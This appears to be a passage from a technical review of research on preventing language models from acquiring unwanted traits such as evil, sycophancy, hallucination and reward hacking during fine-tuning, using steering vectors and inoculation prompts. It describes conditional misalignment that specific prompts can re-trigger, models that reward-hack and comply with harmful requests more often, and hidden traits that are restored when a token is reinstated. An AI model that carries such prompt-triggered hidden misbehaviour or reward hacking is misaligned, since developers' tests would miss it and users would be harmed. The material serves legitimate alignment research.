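Steering and prompting protect a fresh model about equally well, but only steering greatly reduces a trait the model already has. On heavy data, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points relative to further training without a defence, while the three prompts lowered it by 0.7. The effect of steering depended on its strength and hardly at all on the starting model. At each strength tested on both models, the number of points it took off the already evil model's score was within 2.8 of the number it prevented the original model from gaining. A single fixed prompt did slightly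 better than the three prompts, lowering the score on medium data by 4.8 points on average.

The two-weight model suggests why. Suppose training has already brought the trait to full strength, with u = 1.26 and b = 0.79. Adding the steering vector, with ε = 0.8, then raises the output to about 2, twice the target, so training pushes the trait down, leaving it at 0.36 once the vector is removed. An instruction to be evil probably adds much less to a model that already matches the data, so training has little to correct.

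A member of the Wichers project gave a similar explanation of inoculation in a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*. The original idea was that the prompt makes bad behaviour count as following instructions, so the model does not learn to disobey. The commenter had come to think that the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

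Neither method is better in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation reduced the evil score to 0.9, while steering at the closest comparable strength left it at 55.8. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both methods almost completely prevented pirate speech, Spanish and capital letters. Hallucination was harder to prevent. Training alone raised the hallucination score to 99.3, compared with 86.0 with strong steering and 60.7 with inoculation.

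### What else the treatments change

To measure the effect on harmless learning, Grant and colleagues converted every response in the heavy "evil" data to capital letters. An ideal defence would prevent the model from learning the evil trait while still letting it learn to write in capitals.

| Treatment during training | Evil score | Share of letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
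| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Ten prompts, one drawn per example | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One fixed prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Every setting that nearly eliminated the evil also blocked most of the capitals. Tan and colleagues had found inoculation more selective, and their training recipe explains part of the difference. When Grant and colleagues switched to that recipe, which uses smaller adapters, a higher learning rate and a single epoch, 39% of the capitalisation got through with one "evil" prompt, up from 2%, but so did 10% of the evil, also up from 2%.

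Steering can also affect traits it was not meant to change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data showing hallucination or sycophancy and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. General knowledge and coherence held steady as the researchers increased the steering strength from 0 to 3, but steering with the hallucination vector made the models far more likely to refuse. Compliance on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three models.

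This side effect may mostly reverse damage from the training data. Without steering, the models trained on hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy data (61% against 8% for Llama). A model hallucinates when it answers a question it should decline, so the vector may partly represent a general willingness to answer. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and some were undesirable. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small differences may be noise, but the large drops appeared in all three models.

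The weak result Tang and colleagues got on hallucination also shows that results depend heavily on the training data. Chen and Arditi had kept hallucination at its original level, but their data contained true facts, and hallucination was only a possible by-product of training on them. Tang and colleagues trained on responses chosen because they were hallucinated, which pushed the model much more strongly toward the trait. Chen and Arditi also steered at every layer instead of one.

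An inoculated model may become more likely to follow bad instructions. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of six models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked more when told to hack than a model trained on the same data without inoculation, and it also complied with harmful requests more often. Their preliminary runs suggest that the protection can weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually comes to interpret the instruction differently.

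Suppressing a trait may also not teach the model the opposite behaviour. To stop being sycophantic about a wrong answer, a model has to reject it and give the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test of Wichers and colleagues so that models could not pass it by a shortcut, and found that inoculation rarely led models to correct wrong answers. The training data contain no examples of the assistant correcting a user, so removing the pressure to agree does not show the model what to do instead.

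### Does the model learn the trait only for the training prompt?

Inoculation may work less well than its results suggest. Every training example contains the prompt and ordinary conversations do not, so the model may learn the trait in full but show it only in contexts that resemble training. Riché and Warncke (2026), who also co-wrote Tan and colleagues' paper, call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If conditionalization were the whole explanation, any fixed prompt would work as well as one that describes the trait, and harmless learned behaviors would disappear from ordinary conversations along with harmful ones.

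Riché and Warncke tested this in set-ups from both original papers. In some of them, fixed prompts unrelated to the trait suppressed it. One irrelevant prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" also substantially reduced it, without any inoculation. In another set-up, a fixed request for playful answers suppressed the playfulness, but also the French that the model was supposed to learn.

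The results varied a good deal, however. When the data taught Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more widely. Each data point also came from a single training run. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of inoculation's effect in at least some cases, but they cannot say how much.

#### Prompts that bring the trait back

The most direct evidence for the conditional account is that certain prompts can bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that the system prompt "You write insecure code", which was never used in training, could bring back broad misalignment in their inoculated models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with three datasets in *Conditional misalignment*. Inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when given the original inoculation prompt, harmless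 prompts of a similar form, or even prompts that meant the opposite.

Mixing harmful training data with ordinary data can have the same weakness as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for output formatted as a Python string. Conditional misbehaviour can therefore arise whenever a recognisable feature distinguishes the bad training examples from developers' tests.

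Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested which prompts act as triggers in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained inoculated versions of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of bad advice. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original inoculation prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Some of that increase may be ordinary obedience, since a model without this training may also play a villain when asked. But less direct prompts, such as one asking for unusual tips, also raised the rate.

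For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model began its answer and compared it with the average activation on the inoculated training examples. The more similar the two were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7B models and 0.77 in the 14B models. Similarity between the texts of the prompts was less predictive, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was greater in models inoculated against capital letters, where the correlation was about 0.9 for activation similarity and slightly negative for text similarity. This would explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can trigger the behaviour, since the model may represent it much like the training prompt. These are correlations, so they do not show that the similar activation causes the behaviour.

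Grant and colleagues also found signs of conditional learning. Changing the system prompt between training and testing lowered the evil score from 33.3 to 4.8 after steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation, but by only 6.7 points in the undefended model. Much of the evil behaviour that remained despite the defences was therefore tied to the training context. Training with ten prompts that all request evil protected the model far less than training with one. This also suggests conditional learning, because the ten prompts mean much the same as the one but give the model a less consistent cue.

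#### Why a fixed cue is not enough

Grant and colleagues found that meaningless cues barely reduced the evil score, which suggests that the model needs more than a cue. A random vector of the same length as the persona vector left 98% of the evil score measured without a defense, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. Random-sentence prompts left 97%, and neutral instructions left 95%. Prompts requesting sycophancy were an exception. They left 66% on average, with final scores ranging from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording.

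The original papers contain similar controls. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did much worse than inoculation prompts. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt about flawed code but didn't mention the flaw. It did not prevent emergent misalignment. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. A prompt saying that the assistant was evil only when it saw an unusual token made the trigger far less effective, while a prompt saying only that the assistant was evil helped much less.

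In one control, Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before it. Each prompt could serve equally well as a fixed cue before and after, so the difference must come from what the model had learned to associate with it.

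Two further results are hard to explain by conditionalization alone. First, in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing, where a purely conditional trait should have appeared in full. Second, steering lowered a trait that the model already had. If the model had only tied what it newly learned to the vector, it would have kept its old behaviour when the vector was absent.

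The two accounts can both be partly right. Riché and Warncke suggest that with inoculation, the model quickly learns to show the unwanted trait when the prompt is present, and the data then put little pressure on it to learn the trait in general. The model learns this faster when the prompt describes the trait, because it already connects the two. This would also explain why inoculation worked for Qwen2-7B on coding problems, although the prompts had no visible effect before training. The model could have learned the connection in the first steps. On this view, supplying the trait reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour, but the model keeps the behaviour it learned for the prompt, and a similar prompt can bring it out.

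### Weakening the link to the prompt

One remedy is to vary the prompt's wording so that no fixed phrase can serve as a cue. Riché and Warncke used thousands of rephrasings and recovered most of the wanted traits that a fixed prompt had suppressed. But the unwanted trait also came back in most of their set-ups, and the protection disappeared with insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misalignment when the model generated the training responses itself, or when the responses included written reasoning, though neither eliminated it. This is encouraging for Anthropic's use of the method, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own responses and often reasons before answering. However, the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which only approximates that setting.

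In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a prompt that requests hacking also makes the model hack more often in that data. A variant called recontextualization addresses this by having the model generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then training it on them under a prompt that permits it.

Other variants change the label attached to the bad examples. Stratified inoculation adds clean examples without the label. A password-locked version adds a password to the English request, so that developers can block the password later. Inoculation adapters replace the prompt with a small frozen set of extra weights, which a user cannot type. Africa and Holmes compared these methods on the same sports advice as GRAFT. Stratified inoculation best preserved the desirable trait, historical background, but the English request still brought misalignment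 back. In the password-locked models, variants of the password could bring back the unwanted trait. The adapters weakened the trigger in two of three models but erased the desirable trait.

#### Invented words

Africa and Holmes's own method, neologism inoculation prompting, uses an invented word as the label:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Freeze everything else and train only the token's own vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without. The training questions ask, for example, which of two answers shows more of the new word.
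2. Fine-tune on the harmful examples with the new token as the entire system prompt, and mix in clean examples under other prompts.
3. Delete the token's vectors before release. Whatever a user types, the model can no longer receive the token.

The method made the trait much harder to bring back. In the cases where the test was informative, typing the English request produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, but at most 8% of the time after the new method. On sports and finance, Africa and Holmes tried 21 kinds of typed prompt, including translations and imitations of the token. On a danger scale from 0 to 1, no prompt made a model's advice score more than 0.02 above the original model's under the same prompt.

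A new token is not enough without the first step. When Africa and Holmes gave an untrained token the vectors of the word "thing", typing "thing" restored the trait in two of the three models. When they gave it random vectors, typing the letter "z" restored the trait in Qwen. The label's meaning matters here too, because it determines which ordinary words have the same effect as the label.

However, the trait is still in the model, and it returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back. An automated search that used the model's weights also found prompts that partly restored it in Gemma and OLMo, though not in Qwen. Hiding a trait could be useful when a developer wants to reserve a skill for trusted users, but it gives less assurance than deleting the trait, which gradient routing aims to do. The method also failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment, and it weakened the desirable trait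 in OLMo. Between 15% and 49% of OLMo's answers gave historical background, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation.

#### Quarantine tokens

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a new token its meaning earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. These described AI systems that misbehave in a quarantine mode, marked by the token, and behave well everywhere else. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

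The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that was fine-tuned with the same system prompts but had not been trained on the documents. On tests of broader misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Both models had equally consistent prompts, so the gap must come from the document training rather than from the prompt acting merely as a cue. The document-trained model also kept harmless features of the data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose.

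Ordinary inoculation with 64 paraphrased prompts nevertheless did better than the quarantine token on risky advice and at preserving the harmless features, and about as well on broad misalignment, without the extra training. The token's benefits did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts close in meaning to those used in fine-tuning also raised misalignment when the token was absent.

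## What a supplied trait does to the gradient and to the loss

Balsam's description of reshaping implies that the gradient should no longer point toward the unwanted representation while the treatment is in place. Grant, McGrath and colleagues measured this for preventative steering and inoculation prompting, mostly with the "evil" data and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As the description implies, steering reversed the gradient's component along the persona vector and prompts brought it close to zero, as long as the vector or the prompts were present. But this component accounts for only part of the protection that steering gives, and for little or none of the protection that prompts give.

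### Which way training pushes

At each token, the measure compares the persona vector v with the descent vector gₜ, the activation gradient with its sign reversed. The measure is the average cosine between the two over a text's T tokens,

$$\bar C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\langle g_t,v\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},\qquad g_t=-\nabla_{h_t}L ,$$

averaged again over 200 training texts. A positive value means that training pushes the activations toward the trait, and a negative value means that it pushes them away. (McGrath's pirate score used the gradient without the change of sign, so there a negative number meant strengthening.)

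For the vectors in the earlier projection example, g = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.89. Cosines in a language model are far smaller. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. One token's cosine is therefore uninformative, but chance values largely cancel when averaged over the tokens of 200 texts, so a small average can still be systematic.

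Before training, the average at the layer that receives the steering vector was 0.0122 with no defence, −0.0214 with steering at ε = 2, and 0.0023 with the three "evil" prompts. With neutral instructions it was 0.0145, so adding an instruction does not by itself weaken the push toward evil.

A large enough random vector also makes training push against it, because the weights can lower the loss by undoing the disturbance. But the data were not pushing toward the random direction to begin with, so this opposition gives no protection. In three other models, the cosine with the persona vector stayed positive when the random vector was as long as the persona vector.

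The cosine measures learning only indirectly, because training updates weights, not activations. To check it, Grant and colleagues took one ordinary gradient step on each of 100 "evil" texts, with and without a defence, then removed the defence and measured how the activations had moved. At the steered layer, steering made the movement less aligned with the persona vector for every text, and prompts did so for 93%. Four layers earlier, the figures were 88% for steering and 67% for prompts. The cosine therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effect in the later layers, at least for a single step.

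### How the push changes during training

Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement at checkpoints throughout training. For the steered run, they measured each checkpoint with and without the vector.

| Training run | Present during measurement | Cosine at the start | Cosine at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 0.0122 | −0.0041 |
| Steering | Steering vector | −0.0226 | −0.0040 |
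| Steering | Nothing | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |
| Three prompts | Prompts | 0.0016 | −0.0047 |

*These figures come from 100 texts, so the starting values differ slightly from those above.*

In the undefended run, the push toward evil disappears because the model has learned the trait. In the steered run, the push away from evil fades as the weights adapt to the vector. Measured without steering, the average position of the steered model's activations along the persona vector fell from −22.8 to −30.2 and then hardly changed during the second half of training, so the model ended with less of the persona than it had at first. The model trained with prompts ended with slightly more of the persona, 2.2 units above its starting point.

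With the sign-reversing edit, the same activations did not settle down this way and reached −859.8. But steering at strengths of 100 and above also left the activations hundreds of units away in most runs, and the models produced nonsense.

The third row of the table shows that, without the vector, the finished model's gradient was more closely aligned with evil than the original model's had been. The two-weight model behaves similarly. After training with ε = 1.8, its output without ε falls 0.99 short of the target, compared with 0.8 at the start. So the gradient stops pointing toward the trait only while the treatment is in place. The cosine doesn't measure the gradient's length, so it doesn't show how fast the trait would return if training continued without the vector.

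### How much else changes in the gradient

The persona vector is only one of thousands of directions along which a defence may change the gradient. For each text, Grant and colleagues subtracted the undefended gradient from the defended one and found the directions that best summarised these differences. Under steering, the top direction accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of the change, and the next for 3.8%. With prompts, the figures were 38.9% and 6.3%, so prompts spread the change across more directions.

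Steering does reverse the gradient's sign along the persona vector, but this is a small part of how it changes the gradient. The main direction of change has a cosine of 0.254 with the persona vector, so only about 6.5% of its squared length (0.254²) lies along that vector. Grant and colleagues calculate that at most about 8% of the whole change does. This is expected, because adding εv to the activations changes the descent direction by roughly −εHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations, and Hv generally points in a different direction from v.

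Prompts also shift the activations, so they might be another form of steering. Grant and colleagues averaged the shift that the "evil" prompts caused at each layer, then trained with these averages added to the activations instead of using the prompts. This protected the model, giving a final evil score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the prompts. But before training, the gradient it produced had an average cosine of only 0.428 with the prompts' gradient, while the undefended gradient had 0.665. The added shifts imitated the prompts crudely, because a shift added at one layer carries through to the next, which then also receives its own full shift. The result rules out this way of equating the two methods, though a closer imitation might still succeed.

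### Why the loss is lowest where the push reverses

The push along the persona vector and the loss are mathematically linked. Steering replaces every activation hₜ at one layer with hₜ + εv, so the loss becomes a function of ε. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}=\sum_t\langle\nabla_{h_t}L,\,v\rangle=-\sum_t\langle g_t,\,v\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is minus the total push toward the trait. Adding more of the vector therefore lowers the loss as long as the push is positive. The loss reaches its minimum where the push is zero. Beyond that point the push is negative, and adding more of the vector raises the loss.

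In the two-weight model, the loss before training is ½(ε − 0.8)² and the push toward the trait is 0.8 − ε. The loss falls from 0.32 at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 0.8, then rises back to 0.32 at ε = 1.6. At doses between 0.8 and 1.6, training pushes against the trait even though the loss is lower than it would be without steering.

Grant and colleagues tested the link on 44 loss curves from combinations of two steering vectors, two datasets and different prompts. The total push changed sign within 0.06 of the dose with the lowest loss, as the formula requires. The average cosine changed sign within 0.41 of that dose, with a median distance of 0.18. The average cosine is less exact because it gives every token equal weight, however long its gradient. Suppose one token has a gradient of length 10 with a component of 0.9 toward the trait, and another has a gradient of length 1 with a component of −0.2.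 The total push is 0.7 toward the trait, but the cosines are 0.09 and −0.2, so their average is negative.

The reversal of the push and the rise in the loss therefore describe the same curve, the first by its slope and the second by its height. The curve also shows some overlap between the two defences. With the "evil" prompts in place, the loss reached its minimum at a smaller dose of the "evil" vector, as if the prompts had already supplied some of what the vector supplies.

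### Does the supplied trait explain the data away?

The usual account is that both methods explain the trait away. For Bhalla and colleagues, a prompt explains a trait if it raises the log-probability of responses in proportion to how strongly they show the trait, so training only has to fit the rest of the response. They describe steering in the same way, as making responses with the trait more likely so that training doesn't push the model to strengthen it. Tan and colleagues similarly proposed that specifying a trait in the prompt makes it less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general.

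This account predicts that a defence should lower the loss on data that show the trait, because the loss is a negative log-probability. Before training, the prompts lowered the average loss on the "evil" data from 3.703 to 3.358 nats per token, but steering at ε = 2 raised it to 3.968.

Weak steering does lower the loss. The cosine for the "evil" vector crosses zero at about ε = 0.56, close to the dose at which the vector best accounts for the data. Protection is weak near that dose and keeps growing at larger ones, whereas it should peak there and then decline if explaining away were the whole mechanism. At ε = 0.5, steering lowered the score of an already evil model by only 8.9 points. A fresh model trained on the "evil" data scored 91.7 without steering, 44.5 at ε = 1.5, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9.

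The same happened in three other models. At ε = 9, steering raised the loss by 3.3 to 7.3 nats, and the final evil scores were between 12.7 and 23.1, compared with 90.4 to 92.6 without a defence. Even a rise of 3.3 nats cuts the probability of the correct token to about 1/27 of its former value, on a geometric average, so the vector is not helping the model predict the training text.

At the doses that protect best, steering supplies more of the trait than the data contain, and training corrects the excess, as in the two-weight model at ε = 1.8. An experiment by Chen and Arditi is consistent with this. They steered while training on ordinary medical answers and on the model's own answers. Neither dataset encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, but steering still lowered both traits from their original levels to about zero.

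The usual account is partly right. As Bhalla and colleagues say, the model has no incentive to strengthen the trait under steering. But it also has an incentive to weaken the trait, which their account of explaining away leaves out.

The explanation fits prompts better, because it accounts for why they do little for a model that already has the trait. On the medium "evil" data, the cosine was 0.0141 in the original model and −0.0039 in a model that had already trained on that data. The second model already gave the text high probability, so a prompt could reduce the loss only slightly. Tan and colleagues also tracked how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned individual traits from answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model kept learning to capitalise, which was not in the instruction. Under a neutral prompt, capitalised English answers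 soon became highly probable, while the probability of uncapitalised Spanish answers quickly levelled off.

But the size of the fall in the loss does not determine how well a prompt protects. In Qwen2.5-14B, a single "evil" prompt lowered the loss by 0.678 nats and led to a final evil score of 0.9. A set of ten prompts, with one drawn for each example, lowered the loss by nearly as much, 0.629 nats, but the final score was 64.1. The starting gradient did not predict protection either. In runs on sycophantic data, a set of five prompts gave a starting cosine of −0.0063, well within the range for single prompts, but the final score was 79.5, compared with an average of 5.6 for single prompts. Measurements taken before training do not capture whether the prompt stays the same from one example to the next. The advantage of a fixed prompt must therefore build up over many steps, which is consistent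 with conditional learning.

### Editing the gradient while a defence is in place

Deleting the gradient's component along the persona vector did not protect a model trained without a defence. Grant and colleagues made the same edits while training with each defence, which tests how much the defence depends on that component.

| Defence | No edit | Component removed | Forced to attenuate | Forced to amplify |
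|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, ε = 2 | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Three prompts | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |

*Evil scores after one epoch on the "evil" data. The undefended model scored 90.0.*

Removing the component weakened steering, raising the score to 43.2. The same edits along a random direction gave scores between 20.8 and 31.0, so the rise is unlikely to be a side effect of editing the gradient. Steering without the component still kept the score about 47 points below the undefended level, which is roughly 70% of its usual protection. Most of the protection must therefore come from the rest of the gradient, or from the changed forward pass that produces it.

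The two-weight model shows how this could happen. Suppose ε is 1.8 and the engineer blocks the gradient of b, the weight that writes the trait. The other weight, u, can still correct the excess by shrinking from 1 to 0.5, and the trait ends at 0.1. It would have ended at 0.01 without the block and at 1 without steering. Reversing the push to write the trait helps, but some of the protection comes from later layers learning to read the trait less strongly, which doesn't require the blocked gradient.

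Prompts kept all of their protection when the component was deleted, as expected, since they had already reduced it to nearly zero. That reduction cannot be why prompts work, because deleting the component does nothing to protect an undefended model. Prompts must change something else in the gradient that matters more, which Grant and colleagues have not identified.

Forced amplification overrode both defences but considerably reduced coherence. On normal data, however, it gave a peak evil score of 98.4 without a defence, 73.6 with prompts and 1.0 with steering. This fits the idea that steering adds its own counter-pressure, whereas prompts mostly remove pressure that comes from the data.

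### Other traits and models

Grant and colleagues repeated the measurements for other traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The cosines below were measured before training and the scores after it. Each cosine is with the persona vector of that row's trait.

| Trait | Cosine: none | Cosine: steering | Cosine: prompts | Score: none | Score: steering | Score: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
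| Sycophancy | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | −0.0070 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 0.0057 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Pirate speech | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | −0.0148 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | −0.0018 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Capital letters | 0.0055 | −0.0238 | −0.0061 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimism | 0.0062 | −0.0331 | −0.0053 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 |

*Steering used ε = 2, or ε = 9 for hallucination. The original model already scored 77.7 for optimism.*

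Steering moved the cosine further than prompts did for every trait except Spanish. For evil, steering reversed the push, while prompts only cancelled it and left the cosine near zero. That contrast is less general, because the cosine with prompts was also negative for five of the seven traits.

Spanish is an exception, which the cosine's link with the loss explains. The Spanish vector raises the loss by several nats at quite small doses, but the loss briefly levels off around ε = 2, where both its slope and the cosine are close to zero. The cosine is −0.0923 at ε = 1.5 and −0.0534 at ε = 3. The training dose happened to fall on this flat stretch, and steering still blocked the trait completely.

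Hallucination is a more serious exception, because steering largely failed even though the cosine moved far in the right direction. Tang and colleagues independently got a weak result too. Chen and Arditi had more success, but it is unclear whether that came from their data or from steering at every layer.

In three more models, training on evil data again pushed toward the trait without a defence (cosines of 0.0186 in Qwen3-4B, 0.0112 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.0034 in Llama-3.1-8B) and away from it with steering. Llama's cosine shifted the most, to −0.0646, while Qwen3-4B's only reached −0.0233, but Llama's final evil score was worse, at 55.8 compared with 42.2. Steering at that dose also lowered Qwen3-4B's loss by 0.112 nats, so the dose was in the range where the push has reversed but the loss has not yet climbed back.

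Qwen3-4B refused to play an evil assistant, so the usual recipe produced a vector that separated refusals from ordinary answers. Steering with that vector gave no protection, and a cosine computed with it would be a poor measure of the evil trait. Grant and colleagues had to build the vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on text written by Qwen2.5-14B instead.

#### Forecasts made before training

If the sign of the cosine matters, it should indicate whether a vector made for one trait will protect against another. Grant and colleagues computed the cosine for the evil and sycophancy vectors before training. At ε = 5, the evil vector's cosine reached −0.037 or lower along both traits. The sycophancy vector's cosine reached −0.044 along its own trait but no lower than −0.003 along evil. The evil vector should therefore protect against both traits, and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

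The training results supported this, though not dramatically. On evil data, the sycophancy vector at ε = 5 lowered the score only from 91.7 to 81.4. On sycophantic data, the evil vector at the same strength lowered it from 94.1 to 59.2. That is real protection, but the sycophancy vector lowered the score slightly further, to 56.2, at less than a third of the strength (ε = 1.5).

A second test used Qwen3-4B and two traits that had not been used to develop the method for that model. This time the researchers averaged the gradient over tokens before taking the cosine, which gives larger numbers. Steering with the pirate vector changed the cosine from 0.1947 to −0.1406, and training with the vector lowered the pirate speech score from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination, the cosine was already −0.1406 without steering, so there was no push toward the trait to reverse. Steering barely changed the hallucination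 score, which was 99.2 without it and 98.5 with it, but prompts reduced the score to 56.3.

However, the lack of a push to reverse cannot explain every case in which steering fails on hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering reversed such a push and the model still hallucinated. Conversely, the cosine for sycophancy was slightly negative from the start, yet steering helped. A developer could use the measurement to rule out unpromising vectors, since it takes only one forward and backward pass over a few hundred texts. This saved little time in these experiments, because a full training run took about 15 minutes on one processor. It would save more on a larger model, but a vector that passed the test would still need a training run to confirm that it works.

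## Correcting the reward or the training data

Steering and inoculation prompting leave the training data and the reward unchanged. A developer who knows that a dataset rewards an unwanted trait can also remove the examples responsible or stop rewarding the trait. Bhalla and colleagues treat these two methods, along with steering and prompting, as corrections to one formula for the model that preference training is meant to produce.

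### The trained model as a tilted copy of the original

Preference training balances two goals, earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that response. Training looks for a model, or policy, π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

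The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it.

The problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π\*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore the original one with every probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, which is known as an exponential tilt.

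Suppose β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers. The first, which is more accurate and uses bold text, gets a reward of 3, and the second gets 0. Since e³ is about 20, the tilt raises the first answer's probability from 50% to 95%.

A reward usually mixes several qualities. Bhalla and colleagues write it as a sum of terms log cᵢ(x, y), where cᵢ scores how strongly the response expresses concept i. The tilt then becomes a product, written here without the arguments x and y:

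$$\frac{\pi^{*}}{\pi_0}=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i c_i^{1/\beta}.$$

To take an unwanted concept u out of this product, a developer can replace the reward with

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s_u(x,y),$$

where sᵤ is an estimate of log cᵤ and λ sets the strength of the correction. If bold text accounts for 2 of the 3 points in the example, subtracting them leaves a reward of 1 and a probability of 73%. The model still learns to prefer the more accurate answer, but no longer because of its formatting.

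Reward shaping makes this subtraction directly, using a score sᵤ that can come from a probe, an SAE feature or the projection of an activation onto a trait's vector. Steering and prompting supply the concept instead. Let Aᵤ(x, y) be the amount by which the vector or prompt raises the log-probability of response y. An inoculation prompt makes the prompted model the starting point, so the reward still to be learned is r − βAᵤ. For steering it is r − λAᵤ, although the gradient measurements showed that this account of steering is incomplete. Data filtering drops or down-weights the examples or tokens in which the concept explains the preference.

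### One preference pair, partly explained

DPO trains on preference pairs without computing a separate reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that the trained policy implies a reward of β log(π/π₀), up to a term that depends only on the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that this implicit reward exists only after training. A developer cannot correct it in advance, so they have to change the loss or the data.

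For any response y, let ρ(y) = log(π_θ/π₀), the amount by which training has raised its log-probability. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, let

$$\Delta_\theta=\rho(y^{+})-\rho(y^{-}).$$

This measures how much further training has raised the preferred response than the rejected one. The ordinary DPO loss, which *AlphaPO* (2025) writes out in full, is −log σ(βΔ_θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Bhalla and colleagues add a term for the concept:

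$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta+\lambda\,\Delta A_u\big),\qquad \Delta A_u=A_u(x,y^{+})-A_u(x,y^{-}).$$

At the start of training, Δ_θ is 0, so the ordinary loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose the preferred response has the bold text and λΔAᵤ is 2. The loss then starts at −log σ(2), or 0.13, and the push to raise βΔ_θ falls from 0.50 to 0.12 because the concept already accounts for most of this preference. If the rejected response had the bold text instead, the push would rise to 0.88, so the correction gives more weight to pairs in which the preference went against the concept.

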